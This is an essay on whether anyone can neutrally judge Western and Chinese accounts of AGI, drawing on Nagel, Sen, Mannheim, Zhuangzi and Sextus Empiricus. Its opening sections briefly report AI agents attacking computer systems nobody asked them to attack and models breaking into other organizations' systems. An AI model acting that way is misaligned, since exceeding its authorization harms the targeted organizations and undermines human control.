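# Is there a neutral standpoint for judging Western and Chinese accounts of AGI?

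## The two accounts of AGI and what a neutral judge of them would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Governments, companies and scholars in the United States and China disagree about what it would be for, how much depends on who builds it first, and how far it should shape policy now. Each side also has a theory of why the other talks about AGI as it does. A diplomat from a third country, a journalist or a member of a scientific panel who has to weigh these positions soon faces a much older philosophical question about whether anyone can judge a dispute from outside it, and what "outside" would mean.

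Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two AI governance researchers, wrote in The Wire China that AGI is most commonly defined as AI that can match or outperform people on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever gets there first. The claim about strategic advantages is a prediction and one of the main points in dispute, so the definition above leaves it out. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition, in which AGI equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". An "account" here means a connected story about what AGI is, why it matters and what people should do about it.

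### One debate, two readings

On September 12, 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of the US company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Developers would keep training models but take the time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

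Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call that weekend, but President Trump did not. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge. Most Americans who followed the dispute saw it as one between people who wanted more caution and people who wanted more speed.

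In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese commentators told the state-run newspaper Global Times that both American camps want to contain China and differ only in method. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said officials wanted to uphold American technological dominance directly, while companies used talk of slowing down to put pressure on a competitor that was catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety talk a cover for investors whose huge spending had not produced an overwhelming lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI".

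Some evidence supports this reading. Amodei asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and promised that pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Shanghai news site 观察者网's commentary *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), whose title complains that Americans bring up China whether or not they want to brake AI, singled out the condition that a slowdown should, at least in the near term, protect the lead of the United States and its allies. A few days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) added the commercial side. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay came out the day after those plans became public. Audits and safety tests would also burden small firms more than the leaders.

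None of it shows that the fear was insincere or mistaken. A person can worry about AI escaping control and also want to stay ahead of China, and Amodei's essay expresses both. The incidents are also on record. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), another Global Times article, lists four cases that Anthropic disclosed in which its models broke into other organizations' systems. Suspicion of the motive is not limited to China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry seeks rules that protect it from competitors. The two readings differ mostly in the larger story into which each reader fits the essay.

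### The race account

On the account common in Washington and Silicon Valley, AGI is a threshold, and the first country to cross it gains an advantage that the others may never make up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said at an event in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later, Bessent told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model was a step toward AGI and urged more American open-source development to counter China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

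Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing to AGI, but they reconstruct it fairly. It depends on four assumptions. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that a country that controls AGI while its rivals do not would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The usual reasoning is that AGI would automate most labor, large numbers of AI systems would then speed up science and industry, and economic superiority would turn into military superiority. The third is that a nation's security depends heavily on who holds that advantage. The fourth is that some other country is already racing or is likely to start.

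Given these beliefs, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each side 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing scores 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other side races. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A government that accepts these premises can therefore regret the race and still feel bound to join it.

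The account also has a moral part, which Anthropic sets out at length in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. The company argues that where the most capable systems are built will shape the rules for their use. It says authoritarian governments have so far been limited by their need for human enforcers to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It cites facial recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang as an early case. It adds that a lead in AI would speed up work on chips, biotechnology and weapons, and that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety measures. Anthropic therefore wants tighter chip controls and a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also make China more willing to discuss safety.

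But Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest for advantage, which is a weaker claim than Bessent's. Refuting the idea of a final victory does not answer the argument about repression.

### The application account

Chinese official texts more often treat AI as a general tool whose value comes from spreading through the economy under state guidance. The main policy is the "AI+" plan, which applies AI to manufacturing, scientific research and other sectors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke trace the plan to Beijing's long-standing aim of moving the country away from growth based on low-cost exports. Beijing sees the adoption of AI by ordinary firms as a way to do this, so it has worked to supply small and large companies with data and computing power. They also found that most of China's influential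 policy advisers regarded current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. An adviser who holds that view would have little reason to favor spending the nation's resources on a sprint. Their article describes the situation in mid-2025, and whether China is now racing is disputed.

Chinese officials and advisers express the same priorities. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson who answered Amodei, called AI "a consequential technology for the well-being of all humanity" and asked for open and inclusive development, in the official wording of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected the slowdown at a Hong Kong forum in December, saying "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier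 Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that regulation should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. On this account, success is measured by use, and when Global Times wanted to show that China was doing well, it cited China's 41 percent share of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the more than 113,000 models that developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen series.

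Holders of this account also explain the American one. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports an interview with Zhu Songchun, a leading AI scientist at Peking University. The article comes from the financial outlet of a Chinese state-run news agency and was translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Zhu describes the contest over general AI as partly a struggle to control the narrative. He argues that as long as the world believes progress requires enormous data, computing power and chips, it will also believe that nobody can catch the United States. Investors then fund American companies and researchers elsewhere lose heart, he says, and the result is a "confidence gap" in which the American lead grows because people expected it to.

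Zhu is ambitious for general AI. He thinks a general system must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing in a situation, and decide on the basis of values as well as data. Zhu has built a test of these abilities, the Tong Test, inspired by developmental tests for infants, and recommends a method of "small data, big tasks" in place of ever larger models. Zhu, too, wants China to seize the initiative, but rejects the American view of how to reach general AI and who is ahead.

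*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), a column in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, makes a more moderate case. Paraná grants that the rivalry is real and that strategic competition will continue, but argues that calling it a race can make it one. If each side assumes that any restraint will let the other pull ahead, it is reasonable for both to speed up. American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger restrictions, even if neither side wants to escalate. One premise of the prisoner's dilemma above is that each side believes the other is racing, and talk of a race can produce that belief.

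Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that AGI has always been the anchor in the United States, where people take every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem as a sign of whether AGI is close. He said that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that enables a huge number of industries, and that "China evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". His description of the United States matches the American statements well. His description of China probably gives its leaders too much credit, since a government for which "development is paramount" also has a conclusion in mind when it hears about risks, though a different one. Sheehan did not claim that the American safety advocates were wrong, and people who look for AGI everywhere may still be the first to notice it.

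Both accounts are simplifications. Opinion varies within each country, Anthropic itself counts adoption and global distribution among the fronts of competition, and the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has told investors of a commitment to building AGI. The accounts are still worth stating because officials and companies on each side use them to justify what they want to do.

### What "neutral" can mean

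People who ask for a neutral judge of these accounts may want someone who has no view on the matter. They may instead want someone detached, who judges without relying on any particular person's or group's point of view, or someone impartial, who has a point of view like everyone else but applies the same tests to all parties. Or they may only want balance, with equal space for each side. These differences show up as soon as a judge has to assess a specific claim, such as that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest.

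Having no view of the claim does not make a judge treat both sides evenly. Suppose a labor lawyer in Nairobi has never thought about AI. She has no view of the claim, and in that sense nobody could be more neutral. But when she begins to read, she demands proof of every step from Washington and accepts on trust the reply that broad adoption matters more than being first. That reply is also a prediction, and she should ask the same questions of it: by what steps would the advantage come about, has anything like it happened before, and what would count against it? In any case, she will form a view as she reads.

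Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, by contrast, have a definite view. They think that racing is in no country's interest and that the winner might well fail to dominate. Yet for a whole stage of their argument they grant the race account its premises, including domination, and try to show that racing would be a mistake even then. Someone can hold an opinion and still give the other side's case a proper hearing. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear forces, because specialists in nuclear security find the idea hard to accept. That doubt can be impartial even if Sheehan started with a view, provided Sheehan would give specialists the same weight when their judgment went against that view.

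Even treatment is harder than it sounds, and neither side managed it in the September dispute. Global Times asked what Anthropic stood to gain from a slowdown and treated the answer as a reason to disbelieve the company. Anthropic said that the people in China who call export controls futile are mainly officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Both were reasonable to question the other's motives, but neither questioned its own side's, though Chinese developers would gain from the end of chip controls just as American ones would gain from keeping their lead. An impartial judge who discounts one speaker's claims because of the speaker's interests must do the same for the other.

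Even a judge who does all this scrupulously must still decide what "dominate" means. If it means Bostrom's complete world domination, the claim depends on a long chain of steps, at least one of which is seriously doubtful. If it means setting the rules and norms by which others use AI, which is Anthropic's main concern, a country could achieve it with a much smaller lead. If it means what worries Zhu, that money and confidence flow to the country whose story everyone believes, then the United States has already had a good deal of dominance without AGI. The judge can be impartial by putting the chosen version of the claim to every party in the same way, but is not detached, because choosing that version means taking up one party's worry and leaving out the others'. It is not obvious that any choice would avoid this.

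Balance is the easiest of the four to achieve and to check. The Associated Press story by Castillo and Chan gives Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and then Guo's answer about fearmongering. Readers learn what each side said, which is what a news agency is for, but not whether either is right. For a judge, giving each side equal space can even get in the way of testing their claims equally. The claim about domination rests on several steps that each take time to examine, while "cooperation serves everyone" fits on one line. Giving them the same number of words would leave the first claim only partly examined or pad out the second.

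People who have thought about the general problem give four answers. The first is that a judge can become detached, at least by degrees, by stepping back from each party's particular concerns. The second is that no judge is neutral, because every judge's standards come from a particular standpoint. The third is that some positions let a judge see more than others, so we should look for a well-placed judge rather than one with no position at all. The fourth is that impartiality belongs to procedures rather than people, and that partial people can produce a fair judgment if the rules make them answer one another.

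## The case for a detached view

The best argument that someone can judge both accounts from a neutral standpoint starts from the natural sciences, where people have learned to describe the world in ways that do not depend on how it looks to them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the classic explanation of how they do this in *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), lectures that led to his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. The book's title has become a common name for complete detachment, though Nagel thought nobody could fully achieve it.

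For Nagel, objectivity is a method of understanding. A person steps back from her present view of something and forms a new one, which has to cover both the thing and her earlier view of it. The earlier view counts as an appearance, which the new one may confirm or correct. She can then repeat the process. In physics, the first step was to see that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. The second was to notice that the properties that cause our perceptions also affect other objects and would exist even if nobody perceived them, so they need not resemble the way they look or feel. The third was to describe those properties without relying on human senses. Creatures with quite different senses could share the resulting physics if they could reason and do mathematics.

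Objectivity in this sense comes in degrees. Amartya Sen's *Objectivity and Position* (1992) quotes a definition under which one view is more objective than another if it depends less on who the viewer is, where they stand and what kind of creature they are. An analyst can therefore improve on both accounts of AGI without first finding a standpoint outside all accounts.

Suppose a Chinese AI company cannot get enough advanced chips and postpones training its next large model. An analyst in Washington concludes that American export controls are working, while an analyst in Beijing concludes that the United States is strangling Chinese industry. On Nagel's method, the American would first ask why the delay looked like a success to her. She works among officials who designed the controls to slow Chinese companies at the frontier, so she watches for delays to frontier models. The Chinese analyst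 works among people whose job is to spread AI through the economy, so he thinks of the factories that will have to wait for the new model.

Next, each analyst considers the other's reaction alongside their own. They look for a description of events that explains how one could see a success and the other an attack, without using either word. They ask how many chips the company ordered, how many arrived, what it did instead, and whether companies elsewhere were waiting too. If buyers in Texas had also been waiting for six months, much of the delay would come from a worldwide shortage, and the controls would have achieved less than either analyst thought.

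The blogger Murphy (2026) objects that people who change their situation only end up in another one, with new relations to the rest of the world. That is true of an analyst who merely moves from Washington to Singapore. But Nagel asks for a view that explains the earlier one, as the description of the worldwide shortage explains why each analyst overestimated the controls. Bernard Williams makes the same distinction in *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review of Nagel's book, where he describes an objective account as one that is about a point of view but not given from it.

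### How far stepping back can go

Nagel thought this method had limits. He wrote that we could have a complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste and still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. He thought the gap might be even wider for values, goals and ways of life. An objective view that leaves such things out is incomplete, and it is false if it claims to be complete. Analysts who count chips have not yet learned what it is like for an engineer in Shenzhen to have a foreign government decide which tools he may buy, or for a Uyghur exile to hear that the police at home will get better hardware. It would be a mistake to leave these experiences out because they are "only perspectives", since a judge has to understand perspectives too.

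Concepts may be harder to correct than perceptions. The reviewer of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books pointed out that we can detect and correct for distortions in our senses, but we have to state every theory and every question in concepts we already have. An analyst who asks how far the shortage has set back AGI has already chosen a concept. If the Chinese analyst understands the question as one about general-purpose AI, the two may agree on every number while answering different questions.

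When people step back from their own position to ask what they ought to want, they arrive at a new set of values. Nagel expected them to endorse some of their original reasons, reject others as mere appearances and add some new ones. The American first welcomed the delay because it kept her country ahead. Viewed from outside, hers is one country among many, so she has to explain why its lead is good for somebody who does not live there. She might say that such power belongs with governments that courts and voters can restrain. The Chinese analyst's complaint that Washington is holding his country back might become the claim that no state should be able to cut others off from a technology they need. These views still conflict over the chips, but a person in Peru could hold either one, so detachment has removed the part of the disagreement that was only about whose side each analyst was on.

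Nagel would not have been surprised that a conflict remained. In *Nagel*, a chapter on his philosophy, Sonia Sedivy (2009) explains that he thought people cannot reconcile the personal and impersonal views in some areas and must live with both.

### People between the camps

Nagel describes a capacity that everyone has, but some people may be better placed to use it. Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian sociologist who worked in exile in Germany and later in England (Morgan 2025), thought intellectuals were better placed. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), he held that people's social position shapes what they think about society. He contrasted this with arithmetic, as Iris Mendel explains in *Mannheim's Free-Floating Intelligentsia*. The statement "twice two equals four" offers no clue to who first said it or where, while a finding about society usually does.

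Mannheim denied that this made all views equally good. He wanted critics to relate each claim to the position of the people making it, limit it to what can be seen from that position, and combine the limited claims into a wider view. Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity on Karl Mannheim* (2019) quotes an early paper in which he wrote that each scheme of thought offers a partial truth, "correct within its own field". Combining the claims also meant selecting among them, so a midpoint between the parties would not be enough.

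Mannheim gave the task to a group known in English as the free-floating intelligentsia. He wrote that they stand "between, but not above, the classes", although the name suggests people with no ties. They come from many backgrounds and often take sides. Their education sets them apart by training them to see a problem from several perspectives. Tverdota (2022), in *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Intelligence*, prefers to call them "freely bound".

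Mannheim considered moving between social groups a common way to gain distance. In the dispute over AGI, a detached observer might have grown up in Chengdu, earned a doctorate in California and then advised a government in Europe. She could accept the Beijing analyst's report of how the chip shortage affects manufacturers and the Washington analyst's report of how it affects frontier training, without treating either as a verdict on export controls.

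But intellectuals have interests too. Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, regarded traditional intellectuals' belief in their own independence as an ideology, and thought that in practice they served the ruling class. Ito (1995), in *K. Mannheim's Theory of Intellectuals*, argues similarly that in Mannheim's own milieu, the ideal of the cultivated person who alone can see the whole helped to justify the political and cultural predominance of Germany's educated middle class. The adviser from Chengdu has different interests, which give her a standing reason to find merit on both sides. She needs visas and interviews from both countries, and a government that pays her to explain each side to the other will have less use for her if she decides that one of them is simply wrong.

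A defender of Mannheim can accept that a detached observer is biased toward compromise and still want her opinion. People who work for either government have different biases, so her mistakes will probably differ from theirs, and comparing all three views may expose errors in each. This claim is weaker than Mannheim's, because it treats her view as one among several and leaves someone else to combine them.

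### A "third possibility"

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, tried to combine the Western and Chinese views in an essay for Asia Times. He proposes "a third possibility" between Western calls to halt work on superintelligence and Chinese confidence in state guidance, which he calls a cybernetic ethics of intention. Cybernetics is the study of feedback and control that the mathematician Norbert Wiener developed in the 1940s. Krikke takes three steps from it: deciding what a system is for, turning that purpose into something measurable, and correcting the course as results come in. He thinks the West would contribute ethical vigilance and China would contribute systemic foresight. The first step is worth asking of both sides, because a government can race to develop a technology, or spread it through its factories, without saying what it wants to achieve.

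Krikke's middle position depends on large assumptions about the Western and Chinese views it reconciles. He represents the West mainly through people who sign open letters and barely includes Trump and Bessent, who want the United States to win, so his Western view is not the one that governs Washington. He traces Chinese policy, with its emphasis on application, to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas of harmony. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke attributed the same emphasis to Beijing's wish to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and Krikke offers no evidence that favors his explanation over theirs. If he had chosen Trump to represent the West and Zhu Songchun, who has ambitions for general AI, to represent China, he would have arrived at a different middle position.

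Krikke also decides one of the main questions in advance by choosing cybernetics as his standard. "What matters is not who controls AI", he writes, but whether the system of control is transparent, responsive to feedback and ethically tuned. Anthropic's case for keeping a lead over China depends on the claim that who controls AI matters very much. Krikke may be right to reject that claim, but he does so before weighing any argument for it.

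### What anyone would see from a given place

Sen, an economist and philosopher, admired Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* but thought the title misleading in one respect, because every observation is made from somewhere. People can only build a view from nowhere by combining views from particular places. Sen therefore begins with "positional objectivity", which is what anyone would observe from a given position.

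Baujard and Gilardone (2016), in *"Positional Views" as the Cornerstone of Sen's Idea of Justice*, explain positional views with Sen's example of the sun and the moon, which look about the same size from the earth. A person who says so is not confused or biased, because anyone else standing there would see the same, though an observer in space might not. A position in Sen's sense can include a person's eyesight, knowledge of a language or familiarity with a concept as well as their location, provided that the condition affects what people observe and could apply to others. A view is subjective if its holder made it up without looking or if others in the same position could not confirm it.

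Two analysts of the chip shortage can report different findings and both be objective. The one in Beijing reads company purchasing records in Chinese and reports that chips are scarce. The one in Washington reads export license decisions and reports that officials are refusing more applications. If they swapped files and could read each other's languages, each would report what the other had. But if the Beijing analyst said, without looking at any evidence of the officials' motives, that Washington had refused the licenses out of contempt for Chinese civilization, having his files would not help anyone confirm it.

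Describing a position too fully is risky, because enough detail can make any error positionally objective, meaning that anyone in that position would make it. Sen imagines a terrified man who takes a rolled umbrella for a gun. If his terror is part of his position, anyone in that position would see a gun. Similarly, perhaps anyone whose budget depended on chip controls would find that they worked. That might explain an analyst's report that the controls work, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe the report.

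A broad position, such as living in a certain country, also does not force anyone to hold the view that is common there. In Sen's example, a society reserves skilled jobs for men, and many people there come to believe that women lack the skills. Others in that society can and do see that this is false. Similarly, critics of the race account do not have to come from outside the United States. Sheehan, whose doubts about decisive military superiority came up earlier, works for a think tank based in Washington.

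Comparing positions leads to what Sen calls trans-positional objectivity. Astronomers can use measurements from several places to work out the real sizes and distances of the sun and the moon, and to explain why they look the same size from the earth. Sen did something similar with health statistics from India. People in the state of Kerala could then expect to live more than 70 years, against an Indian average of 57, yet they reported far more illness than people elsewhere in the country. Americans reported even more. If these reports were a direct measure of health, Bihar, one of the poorest states, would have been healthier than Kerala or the United States. Sen argued that people who can read and who see doctors regularly are better at noticing that they are ill, and more likely to get treatment.

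A survey about chips could mislead in the same way. A few leading laboratories would report a severe shortage, while a thousand furniture makers that had never tried to run a model would report none. The American might conclude that the controls were precisely targeted, and the Chinese analyst that industry as a whole was coping well. Both would be mistaking a lack of complaints for a lack of need. Someone following Sen would ask what each company was in a position to notice, then look for figures that did not depend on companies' perceptions, such as the number of chips installed and the number of projects dropped.

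### Letting outsiders in

The two analysts might do all this well and still miss assumptions they share. Sen's distinction between closed and open impartiality addresses this. Closed impartiality means treating the members of one group fairly. Sen's main example is the philosopher John Rawls's question of what principles the members of a society would choose if none of them knew their own place in it. Dumitru (2018), in *Feminism, Agency and Objectivity*, describes two faults that Sen finds in this approach. The group may never examine a prejudice that all its members share, and it may ignore outsiders affected by its decisions. Open impartiality includes those outsiders' judgments.

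Sen takes the idea from Adam Smith, who wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we should examine our conduct as an impartial spectator would. Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, point out that the two spectators differ. Smith's is an imagined figure, "the man within", through whom a person judges her own behavior. Sen's are real observers, closer to what Smith called "the man without". The difference matters to an analyst because an imagined outsider can raise only the objections that occur to the person imagining him.

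The dispute over Amodei's essay shows what real outsiders can add. Commentators in Global Times pointed out that one aim of Amodei's proposal was to keep China behind, which was easy to overlook for anyone who took that aim for granted. The commentators were hardly impartial, but they could still draw attention to something that the Americans then had to defend.

The analysts in Washington and Beijing might agree on all the figures for the chip shortage and even on a compromise, such as selling chips to Chinese factories but not to frontier laboratories. A hospital manager in Lagos who had planned to use a cheap Chinese model would want to know why nobody had considered how the delay would affect her. She might also ask why both measured the problem in national shares of computing power.

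Hearing outsiders does not always make people fairer. Ian Shapiro, a political scientist, criticized Sen for assuming that open discussion would move people toward impartiality without any pressure from interests or institutions. Bréban and Gilardone think Smith's idea of sympathy, our habit of imagining ourselves in another person's place, can fill this gap. Sympathy explains how a foreigner's criticism could change an analyst's mind, but not how often it does. Neither government showed much sign of such a change after Amodei's essay.

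### Weighing the positions

This comparison produces a view from many places, as Sen insists. Critics such as Donna Haraway, who holds that a claim to see from nowhere conceals a particular standpoint, may think this concedes their point. A defender of the detached view can reply that a conclusion can draw on many points of view without depending on any one of them. One way to test a conclusion for such dependence is to leave out each source in turn. Suppose the company says it received a third of the chips it ordered. If the manufacturer's shipping figures and the customs records show the same number, the finding is supported even without the company's word. If the finding is no longer supported when the American sources are left out, it depended on the American point of view.

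It is harder to say how much each position should count. Sen calls for "discriminating aggregation" and admits that there may be no suitable combined view, or more than one. He compares the problem to those in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's rankings into a single ranking. In the field's best-known result, Kenneth Arrow showed that no method can satisfy even a short list of reasonable conditions.

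For questions of fact, though, a workable rule is to give each witness the most weight on what he or she was in a position to observe. In another of Sen's examples, one person tosses a coin, looks at it and covers it. Somebody who cannot see the coin is right to treat heads and tails as equally likely, but the person who looked has priority on how it landed. Likewise, a patient knows better than a doctor whether something hurts, but self-reports are a poor guide to how common a disease is. With the chips, the warehouse staff would have priority on how many arrived, and the engineers on which projects had to stop. Both analysts could accept this rule before knowing which of them it would help.

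Nobody has direct knowledge of what AI ought to be for. Bréban and Gilardone retell Sen's story of three children who quarrel over a flute. Anna is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each child's reason is impartial because anyone could accept it without being that child's friend. The laboratory that would use them best, the country that has the fewest and the companies that designed them have similar claims to scarce chips. Someone has to decide how much each claim counts, and if that decision needs another judge's approval, the second judge's decision needs approval too, and so on.

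The defender's best answer is that a judge often doesn't need a complete ranking. Bréban and Gilardone quote Sen's remark that people can recognize injustice between women and men without agreeing on what a perfectly just world would look like. Suppose an export rule kept chips from hospitals while smugglers went on supplying the army. The American's reason would count against the rule because it failed to restrain a dangerous power, and the Chinese analyst's would count against it because it held back development. A judge could call the rule bad without deciding which reason mattered more.

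Todd Mei, in *Are Reasons Enough?*, doubts that such agreement goes very deep. He argues that people's strongest convictions come from long traditions and lose much of their meaning when translated into reasons everybody can share. The Beijing analyst may see the chip controls as the latest case of foreign powers deciding what China may have. If the judge records this as "restrictions slow development", he may agree with the sentence and still feel that she has missed the point. A follower of Nagel should accept this, since Nagel himself thought there were real values that nobody could understand from a neutral standpoint. How much detachment can achieve then depends on how much of the dispute over AGI is about such values and how much is about things that someone could count.

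## The case that no neutral judge exists

Two analysts who agree on every figure about a chip shortage may still disagree about what the figures mean and look for a third person to decide between them. A Chinese philosopher argued in the fourth century BCE that such a person could not help. The argument is in the second chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, a book of stories and dialogues named after its supposed author. Nobody is certain who wrote the chapter, but the translator A. C. Graham suggested that we should think of whoever did as Zhuangzi.

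### Zhuangzi's four judges

The great public quarrel of Zhuangzi's time was between the Confucians and the Mohists. In *The Adjustment of Controversies* (James Legge's translation, on the Chinese Text Project), Zhuangzi complains that each side affirmed whatever the other denied. Chad Hansen's entry on Zhuangzi in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the quarrel with funerals. The Confucians believed in elaborate burials and three years of mourning. The Mohists judged customs by how much they helped or harmed people, and by that measure these customs were obviously wrong. They were just as obviously right to the Confucians, who relied on a cultivated sense of what a grandson owes his grandfather and thought it callous even to weigh the benefits and harms. Each side could easily settle the question by its own method, but neither accepted the other's method.

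Later in the chapter a character called Chang Wuzi imagines a debate with his listener. Winning wouldn't make the listener right, because a person can win an argument for a false view. If neither of them can tell who is right, they might call in a judge, and Chang Wuzi considers four kinds. He only asks how each could put the matter right, so the reasons given here are a reconstruction. A judge who agrees with one of them only adds a voice to that side. A judge who disagrees with both has a third opinion, which needs judging as much as theirs do. A judge who agrees with both cannot be agreeing about the disputed point. Chang Wuzi then asks whether they should wait for yet another person. Robert Eno's 2010 translation, which appears in CNRS's *If you prevail over me*, puts the passage under a heading about the "infinite regress of adjudication".

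The argument that no neutral judge exists is much stronger if it concerns the judge's standards rather than her conclusion. A judge who starts out undecided must still make up her mind to give a verdict, and she will then agree with one side, both or neither. The loser can't fairly object just because she agrees with the winner, since any verdict for one side does that. But a Mohist who loses a dispute with Confucians about funerals has a legitimate grievance if the judge relied on her cultivated feelings, because he denied from the start that such feelings could settle anything.

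### The same problem in Greece

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and philosopher of the late second century CE, raised this difficulty about standards in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Some philosophers trusted only the senses and others only thought, and he asked how anyone could decide between them. If we test the senses by another observation, that observation needs support too, and so on without end. If we test the senses by thought, somebody will ask why we trust thought, and if we answer by pointing to the senses, we have argued in a circle. If we simply assume a starting point, our opponents have an equal right to assume the opposite.

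Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. To know which claims are true, we seem to need a reliable test, but to know that a test is reliable, we seem to need to already know which claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* traces Sextus's arguments to an earlier sceptic, Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century BCE. Sextus comes closest to Zhuangzi a little later in his work, where he says that we cannot use any criterion because "everything that we would take has a part in the disagreement", in the translation in Project Gutenberg's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*. Zhuangzi had shown this for people, and Sextus also explained what goes wrong when we look for something further to back them up.

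Tammo Lossau (2025) argues in *Conceptualizing Ancient Skepticism as a Global Pattern* that we should regard ancient scepticism as a global phenomenon because Zhuangzi, Sextus and the Indian Buddhist Nāgārjuna share so many arguments. His project page, the University of Bremen's *Ancient Skepticism*, suggests that historical contact may explain some of the likeness, since Pyrrho, the founder of Sextus's school, spent time in India. That would not by itself explain the likeness to Zhuangzi. Whatever the explanation, the argument appears in both Chinese and Greek thought, so officials in Washington and Beijing cannot dismiss it as a foreign idea.

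Sextus stopped short of denying that a neutral judge exists. He found the arguments for and against a standard of truth equally plausible, so he suspended judgment, and he wrote that denying that such a standard exists would itself be dogmatic. He compared his sceptical phrases to a laxative that leaves the body along with whatever it clears out. The later Mohists had already noticed the problem he was avoiding, that someone who condemns all judgments also condemns his own. A critic who says that every account of AGI is just a national perspective has this problem, because he is offering an account too and also comes from a particular country. He would be safer saying that he has not yet met a judge whose standards both sides accept.

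### Was Zhuangzi a relativist?

If Zhuangzi was a relativist, then perhaps the race account is right from Washington's standpoint and the application account is right from Beijing's, and a judge has nothing to decide. If he was a sceptic, one of the accounts may well be wrong, but nobody can establish which. Scholars disagree about whether he was a relativist or a sceptic, and some say he was neither.

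The philosopher Robert Allinson calls the view that all values are equivalent "hard relativism", and lists Hansen among the scholars who find it in Zhuangzi. The label does not fit Hansen's encyclopedia entry well. Hansen thinks that for Zhuangzi every judgment depends on a perspective, which people acquire through their past choices and training, but he denies that all perspectives are equally good. On his reading, we can understand that other people judge on different grounds from ours and still find them careless in applying those grounds. He describes Zhuangzi's scepticism as "broad but weak", because it covers almost every judgment but rules out only final certainty.

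Karyn Lai, in *Zhuangzi's Suggestiveness*, rejects the relativist reading of Zhuangzi. A relativist must hold that each conflicting view is true for those who hold it, and Lai finds no such commitment in the book, where Zhuangzi mostly asks questions. Relativism is also inconsistent with his admiration for models such as an expert swimmer and a master wheelwright. On Lai's reading, the problem is how anyone could justify a claim to be right. *Zhuangzi's Knowing-How and Skepticism* (2019) describes a similar tension between Zhuangzi's doubt that anyone can tell right from wrong and his praise of "great knowledge". Scholars have therefore tried to reconcile the "skeptic" with the "guru".

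Translators have added to the disagreement. In Legge's translation, Chang Wuzi declares near the end of the passage about judges that a true affirmation certainly differs from its denial, and that there can be no dispute about it. In Eno's, he reasons that if truth were so different from falsehood, there would be no arguments. He therefore takes the existence of arguments as a sign that the difference is hard to see.

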